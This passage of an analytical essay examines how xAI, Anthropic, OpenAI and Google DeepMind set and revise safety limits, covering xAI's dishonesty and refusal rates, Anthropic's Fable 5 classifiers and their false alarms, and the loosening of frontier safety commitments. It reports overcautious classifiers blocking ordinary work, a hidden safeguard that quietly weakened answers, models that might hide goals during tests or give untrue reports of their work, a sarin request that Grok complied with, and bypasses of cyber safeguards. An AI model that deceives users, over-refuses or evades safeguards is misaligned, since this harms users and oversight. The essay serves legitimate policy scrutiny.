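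In 2026 xAI began to publish some false positive rates. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) report that the two models refused none of the harmless requests in the company's own hacking test. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the requests it should have refused, and Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9%.

xAI tested the models on both dangerous and harmless biology and chemistry queries but reported results only for the dangerous ones. Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of the dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of the dangerous chemistry queries, while Grok 4.6 refused all of them. These rates would meet the old limit if the new tests are as hard as the 2025 test, but xAI hasn't explained how the tests compare.

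### Would meeting the limits have meant much?

Stein-Perlman argued that xAI could meet both limits without making its models much safer. A model with secret goals might behave honestly during a test so that people would trust and deploy it, and MASK could not distinguish it from an honest model. MASK also mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, not whether it will lie to pursue its own goals. Stein-Perlman thought the 50% limit would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing, and expected the score to become less meaningful as developers trained their models to improve it.

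These are strong objections, and xAI's results partly support them. Adding a single line to Grok 4 Fast's instructions more than halved its dishonesty rate with reasoning, so the score depends heavily on those instructions. The limit still tested whether xAI would follow its own rule, even if it revealed little about the danger of losing control of a model.

Stein-Perlman's main criticism of the limit on restricted queries was that a low average miss rate offers little protection if a user can find one trick that always works. Stein-Perlman also asked Grok 4 for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin after xAI had published the framework and announced its safeguards, and Grok 4 complied. By the time the criticism appeared, it refused. One request can't establish a miss rate, but safeguards that stop 95% of restricted queries should probably have stopped one this direct.

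A week after first publishing the criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI hadn't replied. The Information later reported that xAI had broken its policy with Grok Code Fast 1, as AI Lab Watch had pointed out, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that the company was "trying to do so quietly". The complaint is only partly fair, because xAI published the 71.9% itself, though only readers who knew the framework would have realized that the figure broke a rule.

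xAI wrote the limit, ran the test and decided whether to release the model. Its framework attached no penalty to exceeding the limit and didn't even require xAI to admit that it had done so. Unlike at JPMorgan, no internal emails or testimony show who approved the release, what pressure they were under, or whether anyone suggested waiting. The written number did make the breach easy to expose, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%.

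That kind of exposure also depends on published documents staying the same. Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI had removed a paragraph from the Grok 4 card a day or two after publication without announcing the change or updating the date. The paragraph described tests by Britain's AISI, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as could other leading models. Stein-Perlman didn't know why xAI removed it. By August 2026, xAI was listing corrections to the Grok 4.6 card in a changelog.

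### The numbers disappear

In December 2025, after both models had exceeded the MASK limit, xAI (2025) revised its framework to comply with a new California law on AI transparency. It kept the wording of both limits and added audits and internal alerts for breaches. It also kept the escape clause and still didn't specify what would happen if a model exceeded a limit.

xAI repeated its August promise to add limits based on other benchmarks, but it published none in either this version or the next. One candidate was AgentDojo, which tests how often malicious instructions can hijack an AI agent. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, 26.9% against Grok Code Fast 1 and 33% against Grok 4.20. With no limit on this rate, even such a large increase broke no rule.

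The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, contains neither of the original limits. xAI (2026) refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving values, and says its final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. It does not explain why it removed the numbers.

The new version is stricter in other respects. xAI must fully assess each model's risks at least once a year and may proceed only if it finds them acceptable. It also considers evidence beyond benchmark scores, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. Because MASK was such a poor measure of the danger it was meant to track, careful judgment could well lead to better decisions than the old limit did. But outsiders can't check a judgment against a published number, so they would find it much harder to show that xAI had broken its policy.

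Two weeks later, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, which it called "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The test had changed again, to MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, such as the zoo's marketing assistant. That correction is sensible, but xAI published neither Grok 4.5's score on the original test nor the older models' scores on the new one. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new measure, as with the banks that replaced their risk models.

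The same card also tests whether an agent's reports about its own work are true, which matters more for a coding agent. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. xAI has published no minimum score for this test.

Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was 1.90%, nearly three times Grok 4.5's but still low. In the same card, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, although the framework gives no figures for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test for which xAI had once suggested a limit of 15%. If xAI now has a threshold for that test, it must be above 67.4%, which is more than three times the average expert's score.

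## Claude Fable 5: safeguards launched with expected false alarms

xAI published limits on its models' errors and then released models that exceeded one of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set no such limit, but it warned users that the model's safeguards would stop some harmless requests. Anthropic wrote that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and were "still stricter than would be ideal". It promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. The safeguards were still in place in November, though Anthropic had narrowed them considerably.

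### The classifiers and the fallback

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also worried about biological weapons, and was less sure than with earlier models that this one fell below the higher biological threshold in its scaling policy. To release the model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Fable's answers.

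When a classifier fires, the user normally gets an answer from a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. This *fallback* makes a false alarm less harmful, because someone who asks about a blood test still gets a decent answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, however, developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason unless they set up a fallback themselves.

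The classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It blocked almost all biology requests because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

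Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered a much narrower range of topics and raised far fewer false alarms. In early 2025 it tested a version, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, that let through 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around the model's safeguards, compared with 86% without it. This version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These figures aren't directly comparable with Fable 5's figure of 5% of sessions, since a session can contain many requests, but the difference is large enough to show that Fable 5's classifiers blocked much more.

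### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves open

The 5% is a trigger rate, which combines correct alarms with false ones. If *b* is the share of sessions that the classifiers ought to flag, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, the trigger rate is

b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f

This sum is 5%, but three quantities are still unknown. Suppose the classifiers trigger in 5,000 of 100,000 sessions. All figures in the table are invented.

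| Sessions the classifiers should flag | Correctly flagged | False alarms | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4.2% | 75% |
| 100 | 99 | 4,901 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 4,980 | 5.0% | 80% |

The trigger rate puts a rough ceiling on the false positive rate, because there can't be more false alarms than alarms, but it provides almost no information about misses. The first column also depends on a policy decision. Anthropic intends to block *dual-use* requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, so it would count many sessions with honest researchers as correctly flagged, while the researchers would probably call them false alarms.

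An average over all users also doesn't show who gets the alarms. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions are about biology and the classifiers trigger in 1,800 of them. The other 3,200 alarms are spread over 98,000 sessions. The fallback then occurs in 90% of biology sessions and about 3% of the others, though the average is still 5%. The headline figure alone would have badly misled a biology student, but Anthropic separately warned at launch that Fable 5 would fall back on most requests in biology and chemistry.

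### Complaints in April and June

Anthropic had reason to expect complaints, because users had objected to the filters on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 reports that month from users of Claude Code. Users said the filters had blocked prompts in Russian, work on the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and teaching materials on cybersecurity. Some who had an approved exemption for security work found that it had no effect. These reports can't establish an error rate, but they show which groups were likely to complain about a stricter system.

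Before the June release, Anthropic warned of further false alarms. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, called the safeguards overeager, imprecise and focused on avoiding misses. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

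The angriest protests concerned a different safeguard, which triggered far less often. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called Anthropic "anti-science".

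By the next day, Anthropic had apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said that it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement in which Anthropic explains why. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

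That argument is plausible, but users had no way to check it. A researcher who received a weakened answer by mistake would probably have blamed the model rather than a safeguard, and wouldn't have known there was a false alarm to report. Hiding the safeguard made its false alarms as hard to notice as misses usually are. Making it visible may have increased the number of errors, but it let users find and dispute them.

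Anthropic kept the safeguard, but flagged requests about AI development now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about biology did. On June 11, Anthropic replaced the old description in the system card and noted the change in a changelog, whereas xAI had removed a paragraph from its Grok 4 card without announcing it.

### Suspended because of a miss

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. This was the first time the pressure over the classifiers came from a miss rather than from too many false alarms.

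Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified withdrawing the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that its safeguards were so strong that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". It was treating complaints about false alarms as evidence that the safeguards missed little. This evidence is weak, because a badly designed classifier can flag many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. Anthropic's later tests gave it a better argument, since they found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

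Anthropic tightened the classifier anyway. The new version blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this increase in false alarms on June 30, when it announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

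The 99% figure limits misses for one known technique and gives little idea of the overall miss rate. Anthropic published no new trigger rate with it, so users couldn't tell whether "less than 5%" still held. If Anthropic had made 5% a binding limit, it might have had to break the limit to fix the miss or loosen another classifier to stay within it, so a limit on alarms alone would have been a poor commitment.

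### The August update to biology

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests across its products. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the method. The classifier learns from a written set of rules, its constitution, which separates allowed content from blocked content. Anthropic rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

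Students learning biology and patients asking about symptoms or lab results were supposed to notice the biggest change. Doctors would also get more help with clinical work. Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the original fallback.

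The 85% reduction is also an average. In the invented example, it would cut the biology fallbacks from 1,800 to 270. If 250 of the 2,000 biology sessions belonged to professional virologists and all of these still triggered the classifier, only 20 fallbacks would remain among the other 1,750 sessions, a rate of about 1% for users such as patients. Anthropic's remedy is to verify professionals' identities and give them access to models with looser safeguards. That could reduce false alarms without loosening the safeguards for anonymous users, though errors in the identity checks could then cause some misses.

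### Cybersecurity in September, and Fable 5.2

Anthropic eased the cybersecurity classifiers with Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports 85% fewer interventions in biology, but that figure seems to refer to the August reduction, because Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

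By then the false alarms may have been costing Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company presumably benefits when customers use more than one supplier, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Axios also describes the interventions as a major complaint from developers.

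Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard. A *probe* reads the model's internal activity and picks out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Auto mode similarly uses a low-compute filter followed by a slower check.

Anthropic changed both the classifier and the rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 already did, because Anthropic judged that this mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The Amazon report that led to the June suspension was mainly about identifying vulnerabilities, so by September Anthropic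 seems to have allowed much of what it had tightened the classifier to block.

This may well have been the right decision, but it changes what the error rates mean. Once Anthropic allows a kind of request, letting it through no longer counts as a miss, and blocking it counts as a false positive. The banks did something similar when they changed their risk models but kept the same limits, although Anthropic announced its change and gave a reason that outsiders can dispute.

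Anthropic also tested the classifiers on work that it considers purely defensive, such as patching known flaws. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to identify the defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had a low block rate, but it also missed some of the prohibited searches of compiled programs in another test set. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it than it otherwise would have.

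On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again with what it described as strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded the programs through which organizations in either field can apply for Mythos. The two versions still differed only in their safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Five months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was still offering a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people it had checked.

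### Did the warning protect the classifiers?

On a favorable reading, Anthropic's warning let it keep a crude biology classifier running for two months while it built a better one, instead of having to choose between holding the model back and releasing it without protection. Users who met a fallback in June had been told to expect one, so false alarms annoyed them but didn't cause a scandal.

The hidden safeguard offers a rough comparison because Anthropic launched it on the same day. It affected about 0.03% of traffic and, according to Anthropic, rarely made mistakes, yet Anthropic abandoned the hidden version within about a day. Anthropic kept the visible classifiers, which triggered in up to 5% of sessions. People evidently tolerated many more interventions when they could see them. But the protesters objected mainly to being deceived, and to Anthropic restricting other people's AI research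 while continuing its own, rather than to false alarms. Anthropic couldn't resolve those objections with a low error rate, just as Apple couldn't resolve fears about governments with its figure of one in a trillion.

It is hard to say how much the warning helped. Anthropic already had strong reasons to keep the classifiers, since it considered the model too dangerous to release without them. After June 12, the government was also watching for misses, which would have made switching them off very risky. Frustrated users could still use Opus, and most sessions never triggered a fallback. Anthropic would probably have kept some version of the classifiers even without a warning, though it might have had to loosen the biology classifier sooner and with less care.

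### Refinement or loosening

On the less favorable reading, "less than 5%" was a forecast rather than a tolerance, because Anthropic didn't commit to doing anything if the rate reached 8%. Its other promise, to reduce false positives, had no figure or deadline. Anthropic told users that the classifiers would block less over time, but it didn't say how many more misses it would accept in exchange.

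A press headline, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), described the August update as a loosening, while Anthropic presented it as an improvement. Anthropic's diagram supports both descriptions. It shows the classifier's boundary moving so that more requests get through, and the caption says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The announcement doesn't give the miss rates before and after the update, which would be needed to show how much of the drop in fallbacks came from each change. It says that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

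The 85% drop in fallbacks isn't enough to determine whether the miss rate rose. Suppose that 20 of the 1,800 biology fallbacks in the invented example came from people who wanted help with a weapon. The update removes 1,530 fallbacks. Even if those included all 20 dangerous sessions, almost 99% of the removed fallbacks would have been false alarms. Anthropic could truthfully report a large drop in false positives whether the miss rate had stayed at zero or risen to 100%.

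A rise anywhere near that large is very unlikely, because Anthropic kept blocking the subjects that matter most for weapons. The original classifier also blocked so many ordinary health questions that Anthropic had a lot of room to improve it without missing more harmful requests. The August update was therefore probably mostly refinement. But that conclusion rests on Anthropic's description of its own work, which would also fit a somewhat looser classifier.

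Anthropic published more about misses in cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that an outside partner had found no case in which Fable 5 complied with a harmful cyber request made in a single message. For Fable 5.1, it measured what share of harmful examples the classifiers flag and reported that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they catch essentially all of them. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the test around its own categories, and once a classifier catches nearly everything, the test can't show whether the next one is better.

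Anthropic could have allayed much of the doubt about biology by running the June and August classifiers on the same fixed set of harmful requests and publishing both miss rates. GitHub ran a similar check internally before it accepted any change to its secret-scanning filter. Publishing a high miss rate might encourage attackers, which is a reason to leave out the test cases and any breakdown by subject. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold the overall rate, since Anthropic had published one for its prototype in 2025.

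## Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic set no limit on how many harmful requests Fable 5's classifiers could miss. But since 2023 it had promised to have adequate safeguards ready before its models became too dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar promises. All three companies have since made their promises depend partly on what rivals do. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards weren't ready.

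### What the frameworks promise

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must protect it against misuse and theft.

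METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own 2023 work and counts twelve developers with such policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, turned it into a joint promise at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish the result before a summit in Paris the following February. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise was voluntary, and nobody could penalize a company for breaking it.

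The frameworks specify when a company needs safeguards, but seldom how many errors those safeguards may make. Similarly, the payments company could promise to install a monitor once its agent could change bank details, without deciding how many forged invoices the monitor could miss. Campos and colleagues wanted developers to pair each danger threshold with a control threshold, but these companies have mostly set only danger thresholds.

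Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets no numerical limit on a safeguard's misses or false positives, though it does set numbers for other things, such as requiring that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. The closest it comes is a promise to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic had published a miss rate of 4.4% for an early prototype of these classifiers, but the policy gives neither a figure nor a set of test cases, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a newer classifier was worse.

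OpenAI and Google don't appear to set a numerical limit either. Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's current version, finds that the framework relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

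There are decent reasons to avoid setting a number. A low miss rate may not stop a persistent attacker, and Anthropic can't yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need, so it prefers to require a "strong case for safety". It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, which is a serious weakness when a company judges its own argument under commercial pressure.

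### Anthropic's early revisions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic called the required sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed several shortfalls, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required between the tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement.

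Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Both reasons are credible, and few companies would volunteer that they had been three days late. Still, Anthropic responded to breaking two of its rules by loosening them.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14 it changed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The standard had excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning especially capable employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded theft by any sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the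 first time.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around the safeguards, was more likely to cause that than theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't affect the risk much. That argument has some force, but a single thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected an unrealistic standard or removed a requirement it was about to miss.

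Anthropic nevertheless kept its promise by activating the standard. It switched on the stricter security and new classifiers as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold as clearly for Opus 4 as it had for earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid its commitment could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

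Anthropic also kept a promise it made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It admitted then that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and uncomfortably subjective, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and replaced the whole policy containing the threshold two weeks later.

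### The promise to pause

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, with the current one.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Carry out the company's own plans, and promote stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
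| Do rivals matter? | Only through a footnote about careless competitors | Yes: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Pausing | Required if safeguards aren't adequate | Required in two situations that depend on rivals, and otherwise something Anthropic "would strongly consider" |

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without any, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Keeping a promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

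Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever other companies do. The rewrite matters most for dangerous capabilities that its models have not yet reached, or are only now reaching. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. That level should stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research projects and to keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for threats.

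Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both of which require good evidence about its competitors. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it must delay until it matches them.

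Neither duty applies if rivals are close behind and careless, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. This may well be the usual situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

The rewrite did add some checks. If a risk report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and seek outside reviews.

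### A threshold met in November 2026

Within nine months, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its speed squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9² = 81.

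Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on July 8. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic chose this wording because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without speeding up.

In its August risk report, which had a cutoff date a week later, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both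 organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean an annual gain of about 76 instead of 81. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, and the policy doesn't specify how certain Anthropic must be. xAI had the same difficulty with a dishonesty rate of 49% and a limit of 50%. But an outsider examined Anthropic's private evidence and published a disagreement, which nobody did for xAI. Anthropic seems to have gone beyond its policy here, since the policy requires an outside review only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, or if the trust asks for one.

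On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This approach is cautious because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research has happened. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

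Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required stronger safeguards before the company went further. Under the current policy, it calls for the company's planned measures and more outside review. It calls for a pause only if one of the conditions about rivals applies. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic had already completed one of the planned measures. In February it had set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the goal, the comparison and the deadline beforehand. Such a system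 searches directly for attacks that the classifiers miss, so it could also supply the test cases for a numerical limit.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under the old framework, it would not release a model whose risk was rated above "medium" after taking safeguards into account. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new one, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the new framework rates what the model can do before requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

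The more important change allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly.

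OpenAI's escape clause is better than xAI's, which doesn't require the company to tell anyone. But OpenAI decides for itself whether each condition holds, and without error rates, outsiders can't easily check whether two companies' safeguards are comparable. If one careless company gives a second a reason to loosen its safeguards, the second may give a third the same reason. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this somewhat, but a company can keep that promise and still weaken its safeguards if its rival's are weaker.

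OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, though it arguably had an opportunity in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. The model later gave Stein-Perlman instructions for making sarin. That same month, in the clearest public case, OpenAI was more cautious than its framework strictly required. It treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

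In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind and the late model card

Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and lists three later versions, from February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In the February 2025 version, it warned that some safeguards would do little for society unless other developers used them too, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether they did. It therefore made its promise conditional on rivals' actions two months before OpenAI added its competitor clause and a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

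While some other revisions loosened commitments, the April 2026 version raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders. The two companies' standards aren't directly comparable, but Google's decision suggests that insider theft is worth guarding against. In August 2025, Google had also added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests gave an early warning that the model might be able to help people build weapons.

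The main dispute about Google's conduct concerns reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but published a model card only about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google had labeled the first release experimental and said it was honoring its commitments.

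The lawmakers had a good point, because people need information about a model's dangers when they can first use it, whatever the company calls the release. But the companies had agreed in Seoul to be transparent without setting a deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still met the commitment. A rule requiring publication on the day of public release would have made that argument much harder to defend.

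### Was a promise to pause too costly to keep?

Anthropic's defense makes two claims, one about what it stands to lose and one about everyone's safety. The best evidence so far on the first is a delay that it chose. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

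Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have had other reasons to buy, and one day's share price is weak evidence of how much falling behind would hurt a company. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay a company takes alone would be ruinous.

The old promise was more demanding in that it had no time limit. If nobody knew how to protect a model from the best state hackers, Anthropic might have had to stop for years, during which its rivals would have overtaken it. This is the strongest argument for its decision to abandon the promise. But by Anthropic's own account, no rival had yet put it in that position, so it abandoned the promise because of a harm it expected but had not yet suffered.

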